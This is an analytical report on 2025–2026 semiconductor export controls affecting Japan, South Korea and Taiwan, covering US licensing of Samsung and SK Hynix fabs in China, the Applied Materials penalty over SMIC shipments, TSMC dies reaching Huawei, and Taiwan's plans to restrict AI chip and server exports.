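Tokyo Electron, Advantest, Screen, Disco and Kokusai sold 1.47 trillion yen ($9.19 billion) of goods and services in China in the year to March 2026, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Nikkei Asia described this as the five companies' first sales decline in China. ASML alone earned more from China in 2025, about €9.5 billion.

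The Global Times article puts the decline at 10% in one place and 12% in another, without explaining the difference. The companies' sales the year before would have been about 1.63 trillion yen if the fall was 10%, or about 1.67 trillion if it was 12%. This difference is too small to affect the overall conclusion.

Combined sales in China at Tokyo Electron, Screen and Kokusai, which make wafer-processing equipment, fell by almost 20%. The total fell by much less, so Advantest and Disco, which mostly sell machines for testing, grinding and cutting, must have done better.

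At Tokyo Electron, China's share of sales has dropped by nearly half in under two years.

| Quarter | China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales |
|---|---|
| April to June 2024 | 50% |
| January to March 2025 | 34% |
| January to March 2026 | 27% |

The share was 50% about a year after Japan began controlling the 23 items, so those controls did not prevent very large sales. Most of the later fall came before the May 2025 additions took effect, so they are unlikely to have caused it. Nikkei Asia attributed the five companies' decline to Beijing's promotion of its own toolmakers. Chinese factories may also have needed fewer machines after buying so many in 2023 and 2024.

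Japan's controls gave Chinese factories another reason to buy from local suppliers, even for machines that Japan still allowed them to import. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes an analyst, Ma Jihua, who argues that the controls backfired by pushing Chinese companies to develop alternatives. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and China was subsidizing its toolmakers long before 2023.

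Lower sales in China should make further controls easier to bear. If Tokyo Electron lost all its business there, its revenue would now fall by about a quarter instead of half. The government would also have less reason to fear the effect on jobs and research budgets.

In practice, the companies may resist just as strongly. Much of what they still sell in China is probably equipment that needs no license because Japan doesn't list it. New controls on older machines, parts or servicing would therefore hit their remaining business. The companies can also argue that a Chinese factory that can't buy a Japanese machine will now buy a Chinese one. This argument is strongest for simpler machines, which Chinese toolmakers can already supply, and much weaker for the most advanced ones. The decline has probably made Japan more willing to control a few more advanced machines, but not to accept a ban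 on supplying whole companies.

### China's measures against Japan in 2026

Japan also has to consider Chinese retaliation. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China has since taken a series of economic measures against Japan.

China tightened controls on exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026 and issued lists of Japanese organizations in February and June. *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the June measures put 20 organizations on China's export control list and another 20 on a watchlist, and that Beijing cited national security. Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has urged China to withdraw the dual-use controls, objecting that they target only Japan.

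The September measure affected chipmaking directly. Since September 8, companies in China that import Japanese dichlorosilane have had to pay customs a deposit of up to 99.2% of the shipment's value. Chipmakers use this gas to form thin films on wafers, and Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure kind, according to ABC News' *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports* (2026). The suppliers affected include Shin-Etsu Chemical. The deposits are provisional while China investigates whether Japanese companies sold the gas at unfairly low prices.

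China's official reason for the deposits is dumping. Jiji Press' *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures* describes the deposits as apparently part of the campaign that followed Takaichi's remarks. The investigation began in January, at the height of the dispute over Taiwan, which supports that reading. The dual-use controls and the company lists are more clearly connected to defense, since they concern goods with possible military uses.

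China did not present any of these measures as a response to Japan's chip equipment controls. Its Commerce Ministry had protested when METI proposed the 2025 additions in January of that year, reserving the right to take "necessary measures", and again when Japan adopted them in April.

The events of 2026 are good evidence that China will put economic pressure on Japan, but weaker evidence that another list of controlled machines would provoke such pressure. Japan could not expect to end the current measures by relaxing its chip controls, because the dispute is mainly about Taiwan, but adding new controls could still make matters worse. The deposits also hurt Chinese chipmakers, which need the gas, so Beijing has some reason to be selective about which Japanese supplies it disrupts.

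## South Korea: memory factories in China that depend on US licenses

South Korea's two largest chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, own factories in China, whereas Japan and the Netherlands mostly sell machines to factories there. US controls therefore restrict what the two companies can buy as well as sell, and both need US permission to keep a large part of their production up to date.

Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. It acquired the Dalian site with Intel's NAND business and runs it through its American subsidiary, Solidigm. The shares of output below come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*, published in August 2026.

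| Factory | Owner | Product | Share of the owner's worldwide output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND with about 200 layers | 40% of NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | 40% of DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix (Solidigm) | NAND with 192 layers | 30% of NAND |

Some of these figures are uncertain. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) put Dalian's share at about a fifth and reported that Xi'an was already making 286-layer chips. The table's layer counts come from a later Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times as *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. The Reuters account of Xi'an is more convincing because its sources gave monthly targets for the conversion to 286 layers, which was still under way in October 2026.

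Both NAND factories make chips with layer counts well above the US threshold of 128, so the US restrictions on supplying advanced chip factories apply to them. The factories rely heavily on etching machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research. Samsung's packaging plant in Suzhou and SK Hynix's in Chongqing are generally exempt from those restrictions.

Even when the United States allows the shipment, a Japanese toolmaker needs an individual license from METI to send a listed deposition machine to Samsung's factory in Xi'an, just as it would to send one to SMIC.

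### Permission to equip the factories, 2022 to 2026

When BIS restricted equipment for advanced factories in China in October 2022, it suspended the new rules for the Korean companies for one year. Their suppliers could keep shipping, but it was unclear what would happen after that. Shortly before the year ended, Washington replaced the suspension with an arrangement with no expiry date, according to KBS World's *AS Izinkan Pasokan Peralatan Chip Ke Pabrik Samsung Dan SK Hynix*. Korean companies that accepted subsidies under the US CHIPS Act still faced separate limits on expanding advanced production in China.

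The new arrangement used validated end user status, which lets suppliers ship to a vetted foreign site without applying for a license each time. BIS created the program in 2007 and added Wuxi in 2010 and Xi'an in 2013. The Federal Register's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) records that BIS expanded both authorizations in October 2023 to cover any item under US jurisdiction that Samsung needed to make NAND at Xi'an or SK Hynix needed to make DRAM at Wuxi. BIS excluded only equipment for EUV lithography.

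Goods received under the program had to serve civil uses, and a validated factory ordinarily could not use them for anything that BIS's end-use controls restricted. Because that restriction would have made the status worthless to an advanced chip factory, BIS exempted the two sites from the relevant controls, including the limits on what US persons may do, so American engineers could keep installing and repairing machines there. The Dalian plant had its own entry in the program, still under Intel's name.

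On September 2, 2025, BIS published its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which removed all three factories from the program effective December 31. BIS gave no reason except that the interagency committee that runs the program had decided to remove them. BIS expected the change to add 1,000 license applications a year.

The change mattered more because BIS had separately said in August 2025 that it intended to license what the companies needed to operate their existing factories in China, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. This is hard to reconcile with BIS's equipment rules, which presume approval for factories in China owned by companies from close allies. BIS can depart from that presumption in an individual case, but here it announced in advance that it would refuse applications for expansion and upgrades, the ones that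 mattered most to the companies' future.

To avoid processing so many applications, American officials then proposed a "site license", under which each company would declare the types and amounts of equipment it needed for the year and BIS would review the whole list (IBTimes UK, *US Quietly Approves Samsung and SK Hynix Chip Tool Shipments to China*). On December 30, 2025, one day before the old status ended, sources told Reuters that the US government had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026 (The Straits Times, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, 2025). According to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026), the licenses limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrades or expansion.

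An annual license spares the companies most of the paperwork but gives them much less certainty than validated status did. They have to predict a year's needs, and if they guess too low, they will presumably need another license. They also have to plan factories that last for decades under a license that expires every December. The arrangement benefits BIS, which can tighten the terms each year without issuing a new rule.

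### Upgrades that BIS said it would not license

Samsung and SK Hynix have so far increased their investment in China, although Washington may have expected the controls to push them out. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Samsung's equity investment in Xi'an rose 68% in 2025, to 465.4 billion won ($334 million). SK Hynix roughly doubled its investment in Wuxi, to 581 billion won, and raised its investment in Dalian by 52%, to 440.6 billion won. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027.

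The companies have a commercial reason to do so. For much of 2026, AI data centers bought so much memory that even older types earned high margins, and Samsung did not expect its new factories in South Korea to add much output before 2028. The quickest way to make more memory was to improve the factories they already had.

Samsung is converting its Xi'an factory to make 286-layer chips, the most advanced NAND it sells. One of Reuters' sources said the company aimed to process 5,000 wafers a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix wants to move its Dalian factory from 192 layers to 240 or more. More layers let a manufacturer store more data on each chip at a lower cost.

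Both companies confirmed that upgrades were under way and said they were consulting Washington closely. Samsung added that its upgrade complied with US rules and would not expand capacity, but it did not address the part of BIS's 2025 statement that ruled out technology upgrades. Reuters could not establish how much of the equipment BIS had licensed, and BIS referred Reuters to the 2025 statement when asked.

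BIS may be more flexible in private than in public. A single unnamed source told Reuters that SK Hynix has authorization to make chips with up to 240 layers at Dalian and may ask to do research there on chips with more than 300. If so, BIS has capped upgrades at Dalian rather than banned them, and the cap allows a quarter more layers than the factory's chips have now. Samsung could be relying partly on equipment it already has or on machines that need no US license, so its plans do not prove that BIS has approved them.

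The Korean companies' best argument for more generous licenses is the growth of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese NAND maker. According to the research firm Omdia, cited by Reuters, YMTC's share of the Chinese NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. YMTC mostly sells chips with 160 or 232 layers but already makes a few with 294. If BIS holds the Korean factories at their current technology, some of their customers will probably buy from YMTC.

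The controls only partly explain the shift in market share. The two Korean companies together lost 5.5 percentage points, while YMTC gained 10.5, so about half of its gain came from other suppliers. The comparison is also weak because it sets a single quarter against a full year. Still, the figures give Seoul reasonable grounds to object. Washington designed the controls to slow China's chip industry, but in this market they also restrict the foreign companies that compete with it from inside China.

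### The Dalian licenses and the New York factory

In the autumn of 2026 SK Hynix was seeking the 2027 license it needed to maintain its existing production lines in Dalian. It also wanted permission to bring American machines into a second building there, which it had completed in 2023 but never fully equipped because demand for memory was weak at the time. By October, Commerce had granted neither request, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix reportedly playing hardball with Trump admin over 3D NAND fab*.

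In return, SK Hynix could offer investment in the United States, where no company had made NAND for years. Its subsidiary Solidigm was planning to invest about $45 billion in two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, and the total might eventually have reached $100 billion. SK Hynix argued that it needed the profits from a larger Dalian plant to help pay for the New York factories.

Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. At the first meeting, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended, officials seemed eager to find a solution, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). The company then worked with the department on several versions of its applications. In late October, however, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, repeated that the United States would not allow more American tools into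 China to upgrade or expand capacity. The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) notes that Commerce had still not formally refused the license for the empty space.

A formal refusal would have given SK Hynix reasons it could respond to and a right to appeal. The company had neither while officials were still discussing drafts with it.

The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "expansion". SK Hynix argued that it would not be expanding the plant, because the cleanroom (the dust-free hall where the machines stand) already existed. But Korean media had reported that the second building would add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and raise the site's capacity by half. If BIS wants to limit how many chips China-based factories can make, it doesn't matter whether the cleanroom already existed, and Kessler's reading is the natural one. SK Hynix's reading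 makes sense only if the policy was meant to stop new construction, and nothing in BIS's published position suggests that.

Besides Commerce's approval, the company would have needed the Treasury to waive its restrictions on outbound investment. Treasury officials told the company that they would wait for Commerce to decide.

On December 4, 2026, New York officials announced that Solidigm had dropped the project. The company had given up its option to lease the land in Marcy. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that, as of that day, Commerce had still not granted the licenses for additional equipment. The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York* cites another source who said that a slowdown in the NAND market contributed to the decision. NAND prices had fallen across all product lines in November. Solidigm had also lost a possible source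 of money in October, when SK Hynix suspended plans to list it on the US stock market. A federal tax credit was due to expire at the end of the year.

As of December 2026, SK Hynix has no permission to equip the second building, and no report has confirmed a 2027 license for maintaining the first. If the 2026 license expires without a replacement, the Dalian factory can keep using its existing machines, but American suppliers will need separate approval to send new machines and parts. BIS may still grant a 2027 license, since news of the 2026 licenses came only on December 30, 2025.

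It is unclear how much the delayed licenses contributed to the loss of the New York factory. Solidigm had reportedly made the project conditional on them, but by December it also faced weaker prices and less certain financing. The episode shows more clearly that Commerce held to its position on Chinese capacity even when a very large American investment was at stake.

US firmness can look selective from Seoul. While the Commerce Department was holding up machines for an allied company's factory, Congress published records showing that the department had approved exports of about 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. It also notes that the *Global Times* used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American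 pressure. Congress has to settle part of the matter too, since the MATCH Act deals with how US rules should treat Korean-owned factories in China.

The licenses give Washington leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix that it does not have over Tokyo Electron or ASML. A company that needs BIS's approval every year to run 40% of its NAND or DRAM production has a strong reason not to break BIS's rules elsewhere. This may help explain why Samsung paused some foundry shipments to Chinese customers so quickly in November. The leverage would weaken if the companies came to believe they would be denied the equipment they wanted regardless of what they did.

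### What South Korean law controls

South Korea has its own export controls under the Foreign Trade Act. Under Article 19, the trade minister publishes a list of "strategic items", and companies need a license to export them or the related technology. The list mostly follows the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the other international export control groups.

The Act also has a catch-all provision. It requires exporters to get what Korean officials call a situational license for an unlisted item if they know or suspect that the buyer will use it for weapons of mass destruction, missiles or conventional weapons. In 2019, Japan cited gaps in Korean controls when it restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea added conventional weapons to the provision the next year.

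Seoul has applied its catch-all controls much more broadly to Russia. After the invasion of Ukraine, it required licenses to export more than a thousand kinds of unlisted goods to Russia and Belarus, without waiting for evidence about each buyer. In principle it could do the same for ordinary chipmaking equipment going to China. But it acted against Russia alongside a large group of countries, and China is South Korea's biggest trading partner.

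It is harder to establish how far South Korea has used its power to add chips and chipmaking equipment to its national list. The best evidence is that in December 2025 South Korea was still not among the 33 countries that BIS exempts from its newest equipment rules, which suggests that BIS did not trust Seoul to control the same equipment itself.

South Korea had no matching control when BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but the US restriction applies to SK Hynix and Samsung anyway through the foreign direct product rule. Both companies can still supply the memory for Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, where most of the demand is, without a US license. Complying has probably cost them little, at least while customers elsewhere will buy everything they make.

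South Korea is stricter about know-how. A separate law on industrial technology requires companies to notify the government or get its approval before transferring "national core technologies", including advanced memory processes, abroad. Prosecutors have used the law against former Samsung employees accused of taking DRAM technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker.

When Seoul stops an engineer from taking Samsung's designs to a Chinese rival, it protects South Korea's most valuable industry. But a general restriction on equipment for China would also cover the machines that Samsung and SK Hynix ship to their own factories there, unless Seoul exempted them. Washington would probably object to a generous exemption, given its position on Dalian. Seoul therefore has good reason to leave equipment controls to the United States and negotiate over how they apply.

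### Korean toolmakers and parts suppliers

South Korea also has its own toolmakers, though they are much smaller than Applied Materials or Tokyo Electron. Semes, a Samsung subsidiary, makes cleaning machines. Jusung Engineering and Wonik IPS make deposition machines, and Hanmi Semiconductor makes the bonders that join memory chips into stacks. Chinese chipmakers are natural customers for them.

Because BIS does not exclude South Korea, these companies need US licenses for many of their sales to China. They can generally still sell older types of machine without one to unlisted factories that make only NAND. As the rules are worded, Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore equip Xi'an and Dalian with these Korean machines without asking BIS, though they would still need a Korean license for anything on Seoul's list. In practice, they can replace only some of their American equipment this way.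 Making NAND requires etching very deep, narrow holes through all the layers at once, and the two companies still depend on Applied Materials and Lam for etching.

Parts are harder for Washington to control. A Korean company that sells ordinary pumps or valves to China's toolmakers, unlike an American one, is often outside US jurisdiction, because the newest versions of the foreign direct product rule target chipmaking equipment rather than general-purpose components. China's toolmakers can then use Korean parts to build machines that compete with American, Japanese and Korean ones, and only a Korean rule would reliably stop these sales.

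South Korea could try to join the 33 excluded countries by adopting equipment controls like Japan's. Its toolmakers would then deal with their own government instead of BIS and would no longer be at a disadvantage to Japanese competitors. The benefit to Samsung and SK Hynix is doubtful, because most of the machines at issue come from the United States and would need a US license anyway. The two chipmakers are far more important to the Korean economy than the toolmakers, so their interests are likely to prevail.

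### The Applied Materials case

The largest known case of restricted equipment passing through South Korea involved the American company Applied Materials. Its ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. The company built the core of these machines in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and usually shipped it straight to the customer. The outer enclosure and the wafer loader came separately from Singapore. Those two parts were foreign-made and outside US jurisdiction, so the case concerned only the equipment from Gloucester.

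SMIC was a major customer of Applied Materials, buying 180 machines of various kinds for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. In the spring of 2020, Applied Materials began preparing for possible BIS restrictions on sales to SMIC. It planned to start building each implanter in Gloucester and finish it in South Korea, where a subsidiary had until then mainly refurbished used machines. The company called this "dual-build". BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes what happened next.

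| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 21, 2020 | Applied Materials makes its last unlicensed shipment from Gloucester directly to SMIC |
| September 25, 2020 | BIS notifies the company by letter that it needs a license to send SMIC certain items, including ion implanters |
| November 8, 2020 | The company attempts to send equipment for one implanter from South Korea to a SMIC subsidiary |
| December 18, 2020 | BIS puts SMIC on the Entity List |
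| March 2021 to June 2022 | Equipment for 54 implanters goes from South Korea to SMIC without a license |
| July 18, 2022 | The company attempts one more shipment |
| February 11, 2026 | Applied Materials settles with BIS |

The day after the letter arrived, a manager told employees that they needed to "go into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company expanded the Korean site, paid for new testing equipment there and used a Korean contractor for some of the labor. When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester built part of the equipment and sent it to South Korea with all the remaining parts, including power supplies, controllers and software. Workers in South Korea assembled the modules, tested them and shipped them to China.

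Meanwhile, Applied Materials was applying for licenses to send the same kind of equipment to SMIC directly from Gloucester. BIS found that the company had sped up the Korean route because it feared losing business to foreign competitors if BIS delayed or refused those licenses.

The company seems to have believed that finishing the equipment in South Korea took it outside US control. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS rejected a defense based on customs law. Customs officials often treat a product as coming from the country where it last underwent a substantial change, so the company might have been able to argue under that test that the equipment was Korean. Under the export rules, however, US-made goods stay under US jurisdiction wherever they go, and BIS treated the equipment as American despite its final assembly abroad.

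BIS counted 56 violations involving equipment worth $126,250,150. The 54 completed shipments accounted for about $118.5 million and the two attempted shipments for $3.9 million each. The penalty of just over $252 million was the maximum allowed and the second-highest in BIS's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). BIS also imposed a three-year ban on Applied Materials' exports but suspended it, so it will apply only if the company breaks the settlement terms. The company must audit its compliance program, and BIS announced that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible had left.

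The case is weak evidence about Korean companies' willingness to obey US rules, because American managers planned the route and American workers built most of the equipment shipped along it. It better shows how little South Korean law did to close that route. BIS let companies sell the implanters to most Chinese buyers without a license, so they were probably not on South Korea's list of strategic items. South Korea had not restricted SMIC either. The shipments that broke US law may well have been legal under Korean law. If so, Korean customs officers had no grounds to stop them.

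BIS had to rely on its own investigation, which drew on the company's internal emails. It imposed the penalty more than three and a half years after the last implanter left for China.

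## Taiwan: the leading foundry and its customers

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and assembles many of the servers that hold them. US law covers nearly all of these goods wherever they go, but Taiwan's law has a large gap. As of November 2026, a company in Taiwan that sent Nvidia servers to China without US permission broke US rules, but the export itself was not a crime in Taiwan. Taiwan's government had been promising to change this for much of the year.

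### What Taiwan changed in 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 11 | 18 items join Taiwan's export control list |
| February 12 | Taiwan and the United States sign a trade agreement with commitments on export controls |
| April 1 | Taiwan adds 65 names to its entity list and removes eight |
| June 9 | Taiwan adds another 145 names and removes six |
| October 12 | The economics minister says Taiwan will control AI servers and advanced chips, but gives no date |
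| November 2 | The legislature holds a hearing on a bill to restrict chip exports to China |

The entity list figures come from Global Trade Alert's *Strategic High-Tech Commodities (SHTC) Export Entity Management List updated (April 2026)* (2026) and its June counterpart. The 18 new items cover advanced 3D printing, advanced chipmaking equipment and quantum computers, as Taipei Times (2025) reported when the draft came out. The government justified the new controls by citing its duty to prevent weapons proliferation, according to BusinessWorld's *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual-use technology* (2025). If the date in Hamamoto's *Taiwan SHTC List* (2026) is right, the controls took effect the day before the trade agreement was signed.

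None of these changes restricted AI chips, although officials had been discussing that step for months. In June, bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan curbs advanced AI chip trade with China* reported that Taiwan had agreed in principle to follow the US approach, but that the two sides had not settled the performance thresholds. That month the minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said work on the legal changes had begun but several other agencies, including the finance ministry, had to agree (TechNews, 2026). On November 2 his ministry was still studying the matter.

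### The Foreign Trade Act and its lists

Article 13 of Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act puts the Ministry of Economic Affairs in charge of export controls, and the ministry's International Trade Administration runs the system (EY, 2026). The details are in lists that the ministry can change without going back to the legislature.

One list covers strategic high-tech commodities, the goods and technologies that need an export license. Taiwan cannot join the Wassenaar Arrangement or the other export control groups because most governments do not recognize it as a state, so it copies their lists into its own law. This keeps Taiwan close to international practice, although it has no vote on what the groups control. Controls that the United States adopts alone, such as ECCN 3A090, its entry for advanced chips, do not automatically become part of Taiwan's law. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National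 Tsing Hua University, told the November hearing that Taiwan's list has no equivalent of 3A090, according to United Daily News (2026).

A separate list names restricted destinations. It includes China, but only for 12 types of wafer-making equipment (Taiwan's Public Television Service, 2026). Taiwan can therefore stop companies from sending that equipment to China, but the restriction does not cover finished chips, which are far more valuable, or the materials that go into them. These controls have not been enough for BIS to include Taiwan among the 33 countries it exempts from its newest equipment rules.

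The Act's criminal penalty is up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Prosecutors can't use it against someone who ships AI chips to China until the ministry lists the chips. The maximum fine for illegal transshipment or hiding where goods come from is NT$3 million, a little under $100,000. In free-trade zones, where goods can pass through without clearing customs, the limit was one-tenth of that when Taipei Times (2025) reported a plan to raise it.

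These amounts don't depend on the value of the goods, whereas BIS can fine a company twice the value of the sale, as it did with Applied Materials. A Taiwanese smuggler with a large enough order could treat the fine as a business expense, so only the prison term is likely to deter anyone.

### Huawei and SMIC on the entity list

The third list names foreign organizations to which Taiwanese companies need a permit to export. It had more than 11,660 entries by November 2026, according to United Daily News. Japan's list of foreign organizations has 835.

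In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its export control list, along with hundreds of others in China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar. Min-yen Chiang, a researcher at a government-funded think tank in Taipei, said Taiwan was the second country after the United States to list the two companies publicly (quoted in Liu, 2025, *Taiwan puts companies behind China's AI ambitions on export control list*).

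When Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list, SMIC had been on the US Entity List for more than four years and Huawei for longer. One reason for the delay is that Taiwan had little practical need to act. American rules had effectively barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020, and a Taiwanese ban would have angered Beijing without stopping many more sales. Taiwan's list was also designed to prevent weapons proliferation, and a phone company or a commercial foundry does not fit that purpose easily. The government cited both proliferation and national security when it listed the two companies.

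Taiwan may also have been slow to review older US listings. It has updated its controls repeatedly since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but the US listed Huawei and SMIC before then. In Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026), a Taiwanese researcher advises the government to examine other pre-2022 US listings, but not to adopt them all automatically. This suggests that Huawei and SMIC were part of a larger backlog.

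Experts told Liu that the move was largely symbolic because US restrictions were already in place. That is true for TSMC, which could not have supplied either company's advanced chips anyway. It is less clearly true for smaller Taiwanese companies that sell Chinese chip factories parts or materials with no link to American technology. Taiwan's permit requirement covers those sales, which US law may not.

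### How TSMC dies reached Huawei

The listing came about half a year after the best-known failure of the US chip controls. In late 2024, TSMC-made dies were reportedly found inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020. The suspicion was that chips it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had been passed to Huawei.

A foundry in TSMC's position could have learned something at each stage, though this is not evidence of what TSMC actually knew.

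| Stage | What the foundry could see | What it could not easily see |
|---|---|---|
| The designer submits a design | The size of the die, its layout and a fair idea of its computing power | Who really commissioned it |
| The designer places orders | The quantity, and whether it suits the customer's known business | Who is paying the customer |
| The dies leave for packaging | The packaging company and the delivery address | Where the finished processors go next |
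| Analysts open a Huawei processor | That its own dies are inside | – |

TSMC had its best chance to catch the problem at the design stage, because once the dies reached a packager it depended on others to be honest. It had manufactured Huawei's chips for years, so its engineers could compare a new design with older Huawei ones. An unusually large order from a small customer would also have been a warning.

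A US rule aimed at Huawei applies when a seller knows or should know that Huawei is involved. But a chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds needs a license for any buyer in China. The foundry's sincere belief that Sophgo was the real customer would therefore not have excused an unlicensed sale of such a chip.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments of advanced chips to China. Two months later it issued a rule requiring foundries to presume that advanced logic chips are restricted. According to Liu, Reuters reported that Commerce was investigating and that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If BIS applied its usual maximum of twice the value of the sales, a penalty of that size would imply at least $500 million in sales. Neither TSMC nor BIS appears to have published the number of dies, and no settlement or penalty seems to have been made public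 since.

Taiwanese law would probably not have prevented any of this. Taiwan did not restrict AI chips going to China, and Huawei was not yet on its entity list. Even if Huawei had been listed, the order came from Sophgo, and an entity list does little to stop a company from buying under another company's name.

After BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026, TSMC paused some Chinese orders and widened its checks to cover customers' owners, main shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The checks also cover orders placed through affiliates or middlemen outside China. They address most of the right-hand column above, but TSMC adopted them because of an American rule.

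The ministry's account of who is responsible is less convincing. In United Daily News' *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026), it says that Taiwan's chip and server companies mainly make goods to order, so the American customer who placed the order applies to BIS for any license. That fits Nvidia processors well enough, but an order from a Chinese designer such as Sophgo has no American customer to apply for the license.

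### AI servers sent on to China

Smugglers can obtain processors more easily by buying servers than by buying dies, because the processors in a server are already finished. The buyer needs a plausible name for the paperwork, but no chip design, foundry or packaging company.

The largest known case began in the United States, where prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, over servers worth $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware describes all of these servers as smuggled. At the hearing, Lin said the figure was roughly the value of what a buyer in Southeast Asia had nominally purchased, which leaves open how much reached China.

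Taiwan's first case over smuggled Nvidia chips followed in May 2026. According to The Insider, a Russian news site citing Bloomberg, prosecutors alleged that three suspects had sent at least one batch of Super Micro servers to China through Japan and Hong Kong. The authorities seized about 50 more servers that were due to leave on forged documents. Investigators later raided Super Micro's Taipei offices. Prosecutors eventually charged eight people, according to the Public Television Service, or nine, according to Tom's Hardware.

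The prosecutors had to work around the gap in the Foreign Trade Act. The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* explains that officials can warn a seller that a shipment to China may violate US rules, but must charge a suspect under some other law in Taiwan's courts. Singapore also relied on another law when it charged suspected chip smugglers with fraud. The forged documents therefore probably mattered more to the Taiwanese case than the destination did. An exporter who had truthfully written "China" on the form would have been harder to prosecute, though few would have risked alerting the Americans.

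Kung's plan would remove this oddity. He said that shipping AI servers and advanced chips to China will be a crime under the Act once they are on the control list. Prosecutors would then need to prove what was sent and where it was going, instead of having to find a lie in the paperwork.

That may still be difficult, because a customs officer in Taiwan would have seen the goods routed through Japan and Hong Kong as a shipment to Japan, a trusted destination. The legislature's legal research office argued in July that controls on goods taking such detours should apply at an earlier point, according to Epoch Times (2026).

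### A ministerial notice or a new law

To close the gap, the ministry could add chips and servers to its existing lists by public notice, or Taiwan's legislature could write the restriction into the Act.

Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), took up the second option. He appeared in June with the Economic Democracy Union, a civic group that had held three press conferences that year over the ministry's failure to act. The group blamed all four officials who had run the trade agency since 2016, according to Newtalk (2026).

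The resulting bill would require permission to send China specified chips, along with key materials, parts and equipment for making wafers. Violators would face up to ten years in prison and could also be fined NT$5 million to NT$10 million (roughly $155,000 to $310,000). The same penalties would apply to anyone who sent the goods to China through a third country, and courts would confiscate the proceeds, according to United Daily News. A smuggler with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would lose far more to confiscation than to the fine.

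The ministry leans toward using its existing powers, though it says it respects the legislature's right to amend the Act. It plans to cover advanced chips and computing equipment first and machine tools later, United Daily News reports. Lin also preferred a notice, because Article 13 already gives the ministry the authority it needs. But he wanted fines tied to the value of the goods, which a notice cannot establish.

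A notice would be quicker and easier to update when Washington changes its thresholds. It would also avoid a vote in a legislature where the opposition has a majority. But it would leave the existing penalties unchanged. Taiwan should probably issue the notice now and amend the penalties afterward, and nothing in Taiwanese law seems to prevent that.

The two options would also affect industry differently. Liu Meng-chun, of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, expects the ministry to concentrate on high-end chips, about a quarter of all types, because China already makes simpler ones. Listing high-end chips would do little harm to law-abiding companies, which already need US permission to sell them to China. The bill's wording on materials and parts could cover goods that US law doesn't restrict, and losing those sales would hurt companies. Lawyers at the hearing asked for predictable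 rules. Three TSMC representatives attended but didn't speak.

### What Taiwan has promised Washington

On January 15, 2026, Taiwan and the United States announced a deal on investment and tariffs. Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and the Taiwanese government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Thompson Hine (2026) notes that the governments released a fact sheet but not the text of the deal. The published descriptions cover factories and tariffs and don't mention export controls.

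Those commitments appear in the agreement signed on February 12, which is public. AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* takes its authors' names from the two offices that stand in for embassies, since the United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations. Under Article 5.2, Taiwan must:

- align with US export controls in force and make sure they are "not backfilled or undermined", which would rule out Taiwanese companies taking over sales that American ones have had to give up;
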